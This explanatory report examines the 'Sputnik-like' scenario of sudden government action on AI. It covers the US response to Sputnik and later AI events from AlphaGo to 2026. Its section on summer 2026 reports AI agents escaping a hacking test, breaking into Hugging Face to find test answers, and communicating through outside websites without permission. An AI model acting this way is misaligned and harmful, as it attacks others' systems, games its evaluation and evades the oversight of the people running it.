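# The Sputnik-like scenario for AI: sudden government action and why frontier developers fear it

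## What is the Sputnik-like scenario for AI?

The Sputnik-like scenario for artificial intelligence is a prediction that governments will pay the technology little serious attention for years, until one visible event convinces them that it matters and they act within days or months. The name refers to Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. The satellite only transmitted radio beeps, but the rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to North America. In less than a year, the US Congress had passed laws to set up a space agency and fund science education.

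"Sputnik moment" has come to mean an event that convinces a country it has fallen behind or is exposed, and that sets off a rapid state response. The AI scenario also includes the long quiet period before the event, so this report calls the whole sequence a "sudden awakening". Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have the most at stake in a sudden awakening. A government in a hurry would probably turn to them first because they are few and well known.

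### How a sudden awakening unfolds

The scenario has four stages:

1. Inattention. Specialists inside and outside government follow AI, and some public money goes to it, but the people who set budgets and sign orders are busy with other things.
2. A visible event. Political scientists call this a focusing event: a sudden, visible event that moves a neglected problem to the top of the political agenda. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 was one for nuclear safety.
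3. Alarm among officials. Ministers and advisers who never followed the subject want to know how exposed the country is, and what they can do about it this week.
4. A compressed response. The alarm opens a policy window, a short period in which a measure that was politically impossible can pass. After Sputnik, for instance, Congress raised the National Science Foundation's budget for 1959 to $134 million, about three times its level before the launch.

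A Sputnik-like event can alarm people about facts that are already public. The Soviet Union had announced a successful long-range missile test in August 1957, five weeks before the satellite went up, and most Americans were at least vaguely aware of Soviet progress. These facts became frightening only when a satellite was passing overhead. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing more evidence about its risks may do little to prompt a government to act, because a lack of evidence isn't what prevents it from acting.

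A recent example of the pattern is Washington's reaction to Mythos, a model that Anthropic unveiled in early April 2026 and whose usefulness for cyberattacks worried officials. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), policy analyst Will Rinehart recalls mentioning nearly a decade of work on AI policy to someone from the national security world, who laughed and answered, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that July that people in and around the Trump administration repeatedly described Mythos as a wake-up call. Trump was still reluctant to regulate, but many officials now wanted something sturdier than case-by-case intervention.

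These remarks came after the fact and may exaggerate how inattentive everyone had been. Many people in government cared about AI before 2026, and Congress had set up a commission on AI and national security by 2019. So "inattention" has to mean that the subject doesn't change what the most powerful officials do, even though it has specialists, reports and budget lines. Rinehart, who had reason to resent the remark, thought it fundamentally true in that sense.

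### Speeding AI up and holding it back

A government that suddenly recognises a technology's importance can speed it up through money, new agencies or a national project (a mobilising response), or limit it through bans, licences, secrecy or control over who gets access (a restricting response). The word "Sputnik" tends to obscure the difference.

Sputnik led mostly to mobilisation. So did the 2016 victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, which shook the Chinese government, though nobody there sought a ban in response. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, credits the match with helping to drive Chinese investment in advanced AI and adding momentum to China's strategy for 2030.

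One fear is that governments will impose clumsy restrictions on AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes the American reaction to Mythos as a push towards centralised control, with tools such as export controls and gated releases. It argues that these measures may concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while drawing money and attention away from repairing the weak computer systems that make AI-assisted attacks dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues think disruption from AI could provoke a political backlash, which could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as a broad ban on new data centers.

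The historical comparison fits the timing of the scenario better than it fits the feared result. One likely reason is that Sputnik belonged to a rival, so the obvious response was to add more rockets and engineers. When a domestic company makes the alarming product, tighter control of that company is an equally obvious response. This is only a tendency, and officials might instead decide to speed up if they imagine a rival having the same model a year later.

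A government might also speed up AI development and restrict access to the technology at the same time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a scenario it calls a US National Project, which becomes more likely as governments recognize AI's implications for national security. The US government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI development. It might merge the leading efforts or back a single company. It helps build computing infrastructure and races to produce systems far smarter than human experts. Meanwhile, it restricts exports of advanced chips, secures the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and keeps the underlying methods secret.

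The same work points out that a mobilising response can make a later restricting one easier. If the state has already gathered AI development into one place, fewer separate developers have to coordinate to slow or stop it. A frontier developer could therefore easily receive public money and lose freedom as part of the same response.

### Who has made the comparison?

LessWrong's community-edited entry *AGI Sputnik Moment* traces the phrase to a 2011 interview with Ben Goertzel, a researcher trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Goertzel meant a demonstration impressive enough to convince non-specialists that AGI was practical. The analogy wasn't specifically about government money, and Goertzel hoped for such a moment, partly because it might bring funding to OpenCog, his own AGI project.

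Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, defined an AGI Sputnik moment as a technical achievement that makes useful, human-level AGI in the short to medium term seem realistic to the public and policymakers. They thought a ban on AGI research would not work after such a moment. Some countries might ban it, but others would see the benefits and continue. Treaties take years even when the threat is as obvious as nuclear weapons, and AGI technology would already be in the middle of a breakthrough. Violations would be hard to detect because AGI research has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which other countries can detect with instruments. A failed ban could also be worse than none, because the work would move to countries that cared less about safety.

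The one exception they allowed was that diplomats might have time to build a treaty system if the great demonstration turned out to be misleading and progress then hit a serious bottleneck.

Goertzel and Pitt also did not think a ban before the Sputnik moment was feasible, because early AI is too useful to give up and regulators would struggle to tell an ordinary product from a step towards AGI. They mentioned a workshop where a dozen AGI experts tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definitive conclusion.

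This is the earliest developed version of the claim that action after an AI Sputnik comes too late, and it deserves some skepticism. Both men were building AGI and had an interest in nobody banning it. Their argument also concerns an international ban on research, which is about the hardest kind of government action to achieve. A single country could test models before release without a treaty. The claim that nobody could monitor AGI development is also weaker now in at least one respect, because frontier AI depends on what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and data centers on that scale are hard to hide.

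American defence circles independently used the comparison to call for mobilisation. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then the head of Google's parent company, told a Washington audience that the United States needed a national AI strategy, as China had just published one. Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, agreed, and said that the highest levels of government had to take the matter up, as they had after Sputnik. Work wanted free education for promising AI students, who would then serve in a reserve corps while holding ordinary jobs in industry. Reporters asked whether the country would do anything so large without a frightening event. "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind," Work replied. The headline of Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017) attributes the phrase to both men, but in the article only Work makes the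 Sputnik comparison.

Others soon made similar appeals. The February 2018 blog post *US Needs a National AI Strategy*, which also had "A Sputnik Moment?" in its title, proposed national computing and data facilities for university researchers, modeled on shared telescopes and particle accelerators. According to VentureBeat, Michael Kanaan's book *T-Minus AI* urged Americans to recognize AI as a matter of national importance, as China and Russia had.

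The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI, published an article around the end of 2019 that replied "We disagree" to people who thought only a Sputnik moment would make the country act. The commissioners saw a broad bipartisan consensus to "get AI right" immediately, so they saw no need for a shock. The text survives in a repost, the Lifeboat Foundation's *The US is in danger of losing its global leadership in AI* (2019), dated 6 December. RealClearPolicy's *US Leadership in AI Not Guaranteed, But Possible* (2020) credits a sentence from it to Schmidt and Work, by then the commission's chairman and vice chairman.

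Work's position hadn't really changed. In 2017 it was that waiting for a shock would be disastrous, and in 2019 that waiting was unnecessary. But the optimism of 2019 seems at odds with the remark to Rinehart six and a half years later. The two are consistent if the 2019 consensus was about staying ahead of China, which is easy to agree on, and didn't extend to what government should do about dangerous models.

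Frontier developers tend to use other comparisons. When their leaders proposed regulation in the summer of 2026, they named existing watchdogs as models, according to another *Behind the Curtain* column from Axios (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The OpenAI scientist Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Sputnik raised a similar fear, but Zhao is worried about reckless mobilisation, which is nearly the opposite of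 hasty regulation.

The use of "Sputnik" to describe the fear of rushed rules is therefore best attributed to commentators, though the developers may well share the fear without using the word.

### The argument that careful rules will come too late

The scenario reflects an older problem with governing any new technology, called the Collingridge dilemma after the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. For example, few people in 1900 could have predicted what cars would do to cities, and by the time everyone could see it, the cities had grown up around them. A sudden awakening is an acute form of the dilemma, because the move from "too early to know" to "too late to change" might take only months.

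Fist and colleagues apply this reasoning to pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development to gain time for safety work. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they think that without preparation now, their preferred form of it will be impossible to carry out later, even if the evidence then supports it.

The argument has four premises. (1) Governments will do little about frontier AI until a focusing event forces them to. (2) After the event, they will have only days or months to act, because the public expects a response and the policy window soon closes. (3) Officials write worse rules at that speed than they would in calm, because they have less time to learn how the technology works, consult the people it affects, or compare different measures. (4) AI changes so fast, and hurried rules are so hard to undo, that governments can't count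 on fixing bad rules later. The conclusion is that careful rules for frontier AI must be ready before the event.

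## What did the United States do after Sputnik?

After Sputnik, the United States spent more on science, education and missiles, and created two agencies. The last major law came eleven months after the launch, and officials had planned much of the response before it. So Sputnik doesn't fit the argument about rushed rules especially well.

### From the launch to the last law

President Dwight Eisenhower was at his farm in Gettysburg when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on Friday 4 October 1957. He stayed there for the weekend, and his press secretary told reporters that the launch was "of great scientific interest". At a press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said that the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". But the day before, he had asked the defense secretary to have the Army prepare a rocket that could launch an American satellite. According to *One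 Small Ball in the Air*, a chapter of a NASA history, the order took a month to reach the Army's rocket engineers in Alabama.

The United States already had a satellite project, Vanguard, which the Navy ran as part of an international year of earth science. It used a new rocket with no military role, because the administration wanted scientists everywhere to be able to share the results and didn't want the project to interfere with the missile programmes. In his statement of 9 October, Eisenhower admitted that merging Vanguard with the military programmes could have put an American satellite in orbit "before now", though he thought this would have harmed both the science and the missile programmes.

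Two more events kept public attention on the subject. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed half a ton and carried a dog. On 6 December the Vanguard rocket exploded on its launchpad in front of the press, and people mocked it as "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik". Between these events, Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as the first White House science adviser, and Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on the satellite and missile programmes. An Army rocket launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on the night of 31 January 1958.

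The new institutions took longer. In February 1958 Neil McElroy, the new defense secretary, put all military space work under the newly created Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency on 2 April, and on 29 July he signed the act that created NASA. The National Defense Education Act, which followed on 2 September, paid for student loans, graduate fellowships, and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

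Most of the new money went to defence. *Eisenhower for Our Time* puts the increase in the defence budget at about $2 billion, roughly twenty times what the National Science Foundation (NSF) gained. According to Mazuzan's *The National Science Foundation*, the NSF's budget rose by almost $100 million in one year, to $134 million, and by 1968 it was nearly $500 million. Its spending on basic research programmes went from about $25 million to almost $65 million in one year, according to the NSF's *Program Activities of the National Science Foundation*. Eisenhower's education plan was priced at $1.6 billion over four years.

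### Who panicked?

Polls from the time don't really support the many accounts of Sputnik that describe a frightened nation, such as the Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and Space Race*, which describes Americans reacting "with a great deal of fear". The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the polls at a seminar a year after the launch, and his remarks are recorded in the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). In one survey, 13 percent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level with the Soviet Union. When Gallup asked people in Washington and Chicago about American prestige, only half saw Sputnik as a blow to it.

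Some of this calm came from ignorance. In Baltimore, only about 17 percent of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the many newspaper articles after the launch barely changed that. The public was probably uneasy, but not hysterical. Samuel Lubell, a political analyst who studied the public's reaction, found no evidence of panic or hysteria. But according to Michael, Lubell also felt that people in New Jersey had misgivings beneath their apparent unconcern and wanted the country to do something.

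Michael thought that any trauma over Sputnik had occurred in Washington. Officials judged the public's reaction by the newspapers and assumed that everyone else was as upset as the front pages suggested. But coverage varied. The *New York Times* gave Sputnik a headline three rows deep, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* put it on an inside page because the city was about to host its first World Series game.

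Many people also had reasons to prolong the alarm. Johnson was a likely candidate for president in 1960 and needed an issue. The armed services were competing for missile work. *Eisenhower’s Parallel Track* (Shanahan, 2014) names Convair, Lockheed, Martin, RCA and Boeing among the companies that hoped for space contracts as Eisenhower's defence policy moved away from conventional aircraft. The magazine *Aviation Week*, which called loudly for action, depended on the same industry for its income.

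The argument for preparing AI rules in advance assumes that the public will demand a fast response after a shock. After Sputnik in 1957, officials' belief that the public demanded a fast response was enough to prompt one.

Historians have become kinder to Eisenhower, whom critics at the time portrayed as a complacent golfer. Robert Divine concluded in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993) that events had "fully justified" his refusal to take hasty measures, but faulted him for failing to convince Americans that they were safe. Yanek Mieczkowski went further in his 2013 book, disputing that there had been much public panic. As The Space Review's *Eisenhower’s Sputnik Moment* reports, Mieczkowski still thought that Eisenhower's administration was worse at handling the press than any since Herbert Hoover's. That seems right, since Eisenhower waited five days to speak in person and then mixed reassurance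 with admissions that he wished the missile programme were further ahead.

### What Eisenhower couldn't say

Eisenhower was confident partly because of secret photographs taken by American U-2 spy planes, which had been flying over the Soviet Union at 70,000 feet since 1956. The photographs showed a missile programme in the early stages of testing, with no sign of preparations to deploy the weapons. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, suggested telling the public that the United States could take such pictures. Eisenhower refused because he didn't want to endanger the flights, but he wrote to a friend that November that there were "many things that I don't allude to publicly".

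His advisers' reassurances were secret too. On 28 December 1957 Killian reported that the American missile programme was making satisfactory progress. Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* quotes his view that the country was probably behind "because we started much later and not because of inferior technology". A few weeks later George Kistiakowsky, who chaired a panel of missile experts, told Killian much the same. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian* says the panel found that long-range missiles had developed faster than anyone had anticipated when the large-scale effort began in 1953–54.

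Secrecy kept good news from the public, and it also weakened the president's reassurances. On 21 October *Aviation Week* revealed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile launches for two years. The government had therefore known about the Soviet programme all along, and the magazine accused it of having done little in response. After that, any presidential reassurance was bound to sound complacent, whatever the president knew.

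Americans knew little about their own missiles either. Crowds gathered near Cape Canaveral to watch test launches but could not reliably tell whether a test had succeeded. Clifford Furnas, who had recently run research at the Pentagon, told a House inquiry that more openness would have given people more confidence. The Pentagon began releasing some test results within weeks of Sputnik's launch, which was an easy and probably good remedy.

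### The missile gap

The most expensive mistake of the period was the belief in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. Much of that belief came from a report by the Gaither Committee, which Eisenhower had appointed in April 1957, before Sputnik, to examine a $40 billion proposal for shelters against nuclear attack. The committee chose to widen its study to all of American nuclear strategy, and the National Security Council discussed its report on 7 November, four days after Sputnik 2.

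The report warned that by 1959 a Soviet missile attack might find the American bomber force almost completely vulnerable. Its recommendations included raising the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. Its most urgent measures would cost an extra $3–5 billion a year for five years. Eisenhower thought spending on that scale would damage the economy that the weapons were supposed to protect, and he conceded $2 billion partly to keep spending from rising further. But the report leaked, and in December the *Washington Post* wrote that it portrayed a country "in the gravest danger in its history". The historian David Snead later noted that the report had a basic flaw because the committee had not considered how likely the Soviet Union was to risk an attack.

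People with access to the secrets were wrong too, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the mistakes. According to an August 1958 intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Kistiakowsky, whose panel had been reassuring about American progress, accepted the higher figure. *Memorandum From Briber to Killian* records his agreement and adds that the United States would have 100 missiles by then. The U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so anyone who expected hundreds of missiles could argue that they were in the areas it had missed.

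John F. Kennedy, then a senator, was talking about a missile gap by August 1958. In his 1960 presidential campaign, he promised to deploy 1,000 Minutemen, new missiles that could launch within minutes. Eisenhower arranged secret briefings for him that July, but Kennedy kept claiming there was a gap. Historians still argue about how much of it he believed.

The forecasts were badly wrong. In February 1960, Shanahan writes, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 36 operational missiles by the end of the year, but it had two. The type of rocket that launched Sputnik was a poor weapon because it took many hours to prepare and was very vulnerable to attack. The Soviet Union only ever deployed four as missiles, according to *One Small Ball in the Air*. Early in 1961, after looking at pictures from the first spy satellites, Kennedy's defense secretary told reporters that there was no gap, or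 that if there was one, it favoured the United States.

The United States took more than three years to establish that the alarm was false, and by then the new president, Kennedy, had promised weapons to deal with it. The country deployed the 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. In 1967 President Johnson said satellite photography had shown that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

### Which plans were ready?

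The education act is the clearest case of a measure that was planned before the launch. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, had been trying to get federal money for school buildings, but the bills kept getting caught up in the fight over racial segregation. He and Eisenhower had therefore decided to try a plan for mathematics and science teaching instead. Sputnik gave the plan a better chance of passing and made Eisenhower keen to submit his own proposal first, because he expected Congress to come up with something much larger.

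Congress had time to argue about the details. The House removed 10,000 scholarships a year and moved the $120 million into a loan fund, a change Eisenhower liked. The NSF reported that the programme, in its first year, provided $30.5 million in loan funds to 1,201 colleges and universities and fellowships to 1,000 graduate students.

The NSF's budget had also been rising before the launch, and by the summer of 1957 the agency was paying for teacher-training institutes in all but five states. In June 1957 it had recommended federal help for university laboratories. Mazuzan, the foundation's historian, says that Sputnik "merely" pushed the government faster along a course the agency had already proposed. "Merely" slightly understates Sputnik's effect, since the NSF's budget more than tripled in a year.

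The Army's satellite was also close to ready. In September 1956, its rocket had flown high enough to launch one, and officials had warned the designer, Wernher von Braun, before the test not to secretly put a satellite in the nose. On the night of Sputnik's launch, von Braun told McElroy he could put one up in sixty days. The Army did it twelve weeks after the public go-ahead, which was still very fast.

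NASA was more improvised. Shanahan argues that Sputnik had no impact on Eisenhower's space policy, which continued a course he had set by 1955. The argument is convincing for spy satellites but less so for NASA. On 4 February 1958 Eisenhower still wanted the Pentagon to keep all space work, and he dismissed a lunar probe: "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that later that day Killian told him there was "great pressure in the Congress and elsewhere" for some work outside the Pentagon. A month later Eisenhower agreed to a civilian agency. He probably would not have changed his mind so soon without Sputnik.

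Even so, the government built NASA from an aviation research body that had existed since 1915. *Memorandum on Organizational Alternatives for Space Research and Development* (Killian, 1957) set out options by 30 December. Over the next two months, the president's science advisers chose to convert the existing body rather than give space to the Atomic Energy Commission or a new science department, as various senators wanted. NASA landed people on the Moon in 1969, though Kennedy had set that goal and Eisenhower thought it a stunt. ARPA was created faster, partly to stop the armed services fighting over space. It lost civilian space work to NASA within months but survives as DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for new technologies.

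Haste did the most obvious damage to the satellite and missile programmes. On 9 October Eisenhower promised an American satellite by December, which turned an early test of an unproven rocket into a public humiliation. *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* reported at the end of January 1958 that the Pentagon had accelerated every ballistic missile programme except Titan. Two of the accelerated missiles, Thor and Jupiter, were so alike that Kistiakowsky's panel wanted to drop Jupiter. A government in a hurry also tends to back whatever will be ready first. The panel thought that Titan had more potential than its accelerated rival, Atlas, but accepted that Atlas would be ready sooner.

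This somewhat supports the view that preparation matters. But it is only one case, and NASA, the most famous success, was among the less prepared measures. The careful response also depended on a president who was willing to look slow. A president who shared the critics' alarm could have adopted the Gaither programme in full.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The comparison works best for how alarm spreads. Officials who had neglected AI could easily judge the public mood from headlines and take up proposals already in circulation, as officials in Washington did in 1957. But Congress took most of a year to pass its two main laws, and Sputnik 2 and the Vanguard failure helped keep its attention. A single AI event with no sequel might leave much less time to act.

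In 1957 the government had better information than its critics, even if it misread some of it. After an AI shock, by contrast, the company that built the alarming model would probably know the most about it, and officials would have to decide whether to believe a firm with a lot to lose. Mistakes might also take longer to correct, because satellites could eventually photograph missile sites, but officials can't observe what next year's models will be able to do.

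American aerospace firms could expect alarm about a Soviet satellite to bring them only more business, while a frontier developer whose own product caused the shock would also risk restrictions. Some developers might still play up a danger if they thought doing so would bring public money or rules that hurt their competitors more.

The biggest weakness of the analogy is that the response to Sputnik was mostly spending. When the government bought missiles it didn't need, taxpayers lost money, but the purchase didn't restrict what anyone could do. A bad licensing rule for AI could stop useful work outside government, and the loss would be hard to measure because nobody can count the products that never appeared. But officials can lift a temporary order quickly, while the Minuteman missiles stayed in their silos once they were built. A hasty restriction on AI could be easier to undo than the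 mistakes of 1957 if it is an order that expires, or harder if it is a permanent law with an agency to defend it.

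## Which AI events have been compared to Sputnik, and did governments act?

The AI events that commentators have most often compared to Sputnik are AlphaGo's victory at Go in 2016 and the release of the Chinese model R1 in January 2025. ChatGPT, released between them, drew the comparison less often but prompted more governments to respond. Governments responded to all three events, but mostly by speeding up existing plans or taking steps that a later government could cancel. The shocks of 2026 were more alarming than any of these, but by early December Congress still hadn't passed a law in response.

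### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a game that comes from China. Experts had thought machines were at least a decade away from mastering it, according to The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018). *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" peaked for the year right after the match. In April 2016, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan's target for the core AI industry was an output of 1 trillion yuan a year by then, up from about 10 billion in 2016.

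The evidence that the match caused the plan is weaker than the claim's fame suggests. Much of it comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the government. They told the *New York Times* that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan, as Quartz reported at the time, and Ding takes the phrase "Sputnik moment" from the same article. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in the book *AI Superpowers*, applies the phrase to a different match, AlphaGo's defeat of the teenage Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. But the central authorities had approved the drafting of a new AI plan by July 2016, so the Ke Jie match came too late to prompt it. The government also banned Chinese outlets from covering that match, which would be odd if it saw the match as a national wake-up call.

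The match against Lee Sedol fits the dates better, since the approval came about four months later, but the plan had earlier origins. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had proposed a state-funded "China Brain" programme in 2015, and the drafters built on previous research under the engineer Pan Yunhe. Chinese officials were also watching American policy. The Obama White House published the first of three AI reports in October 2016, and some analysts see similarities in the Chinese text. AI was not among the fifteen national science megaprojects listed in the summer of 2016, and officials added it as a sixteenth only in 2017, which suggests that AlphaGo had not convinced the leadership that AI was an emergency.

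Bureaucratic interests mattered too. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes a science ministry that was losing influence and used the plan to stay relevant, much as the American armed services used Sputnik to compete for missile work. Creemers thought the plan was more like a funded wish list than a moonshot with a clear goal, and that some passages were there only to soothe rival departments.

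Elsa Kania wrote in The Diplomat that AlphaGo catalysed the plan "in part", which seems about right. The match probably got top leaders' attention and made the plan larger and earlier, but some national AI plan would very likely have appeared without it.

### ChatGPT and the measures of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Specialists had already seen similar language models, but now anyone could use one. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites polling that found 58 percent of American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months of its release. In the same four months, a prominent open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems. By late May 2023, Sam Altman had testified to Congress and warned of human extinction.

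Governments responded within the year. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and it hosted an international AI safety summit in November 2023. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The strongest US measure was President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. It used a Korean War-era defence production law to make developers tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and share their safety test results. No model at the time had reached that threshold. The United States set up its own safety institute days after the order.

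Few of these measures bound anyone for long. Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule the previous September but hadn't finished it. Congress explored bills in 2023 and 2024, then in 2025 considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal laws to replace them. The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Only the states kept legislating quickly. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports 131 state AI laws in 2024, up from one in 2016.

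Kraus doesn't think Trump alone explains the retreat. ChatGPT made people afraid of AI, but also afraid of missing out on it. France is the best example. It had proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and asked for self-regulation instead. By then France wanted a leading AI company of its own. The French company Mistral had raised €105 million in the meantime, and one of its co-founders, a former digital minister, was warning that the Act could kill it.

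A president could cancel Biden's order with a signature, and most of the American response of 2023 was gone before models could do the things people had feared that year. The argument for preparing rules in advance rests partly on nearly the opposite concern, that hurried rules are hard to undo.

### DeepSeek's R1

On the day Trump rescinded Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost much less to develop. Investors panicked a week later, on 27 January, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost 17 percent of its value. Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* puts the total fall in American technology shares at $1 trillion. The investor Marc Andreessen had already called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

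DeepSeek's technical advances were smaller than the reaction suggested. An article in American Affairs later concluded that people had overstated them. A Project Syndicate commentary argued that a Chinese model matching American ones was unsurprising, but that the danger still justified a mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Governments took a few steps quickly. Texas and Australia banned DeepSeek's app from government devices within about ten days of the crash. In April Washington restricted sales of one of Nvidia's chips to China, but in July it agreed to allow them again. The larger measures also came in July, when the White House published an AI Action Plan that promised to remove "red tape" and Trump signed an order to speed up environmental permits for data centers. But Trump had asked for the plan on 23 January, four days before the market fell, so DeepSeek gave officials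 a better argument for a policy they had already chosen.

People still use the Sputnik label for Chinese models. *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) applied it to another one in July 2026. People seem most likely to use it when a rival has done something impressive, and they usually want their own country to speed up.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

In 2026 the AI products that caused alarm were American. Mythos worried officials in the spring and led to an executive order in June. In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing how well several models, one of them unreleased, could hack. The models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging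 Face to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face hack "an unprecedented cyber incident". Anthropic and Meta later reported breaches by their own agents. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* that OpenAI's agents had also used more than ten websites to communicate without permission.

People building the models then warned of the danger. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly of OpenAI, resigned publicly and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. More than 1,300 computer scientists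 had signed an open letter asking for a slowdown, and on 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global one.

Two days before that essay, a reporter asked Trump about AI leading to human extinction. Trump said he had no concerns and that the real danger was failing to "win AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz contrast this with the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government had to act on even a 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack by terrorists. Hubinger gave a probability at least ten times as high for a far worse outcome.

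Some officials wanted to do more. Michael Garcia, who had left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". When technology executives heard about a possible new policy, they would call Trump to complain, and the policy would be changed or dropped. In Congress, no single committee was responsible for AI, and until September many members had thought about it mainly because voters disliked data centers.

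In April, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had drafted a bill in Congress on safety testing, but it had stalled by September, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). After the breach, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from opposite parties, introduced a bill to make developers build "kill switches" to shut down their models, but Lieu couldn't get enough colleagues interested. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and held a hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the senators split over whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

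The congressional calendar was also an obstacle. The House planned to leave in mid-September and return after the November elections. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that a group of Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. The chairman of the committee in charge of most AI bills did not expect a vote until 2027.

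Rivalry with another power helped push the US government to act after Sputnik, but it had the opposite effect in 2026. In 1957 Eisenhower's critics could point to the Soviet Union and demand more of everything, and he reluctantly gave them some of it. In 2026 the critics wanted restraint, and anyone who opposed them could point to China. However alarming an event is, a rival makes it easier to argue for speeding up and harder to argue for slowing down. This probably explains more of Washington's reaction than inattention does, because by September nobody in the White House could have missed the subject.

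The US government did take some action. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump, under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord did not rule out later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also identifies three serious bills on frontier AI, each of which would let the government block dangerous models.

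It is also too early to call the legislative response a failure. The last big law after Sputnik came eleven months after the launch, and the same interval from OpenAI's disclosure ends in June 2027. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Trump can veto their bills, and they don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

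### Public worry in 1957 and 2026

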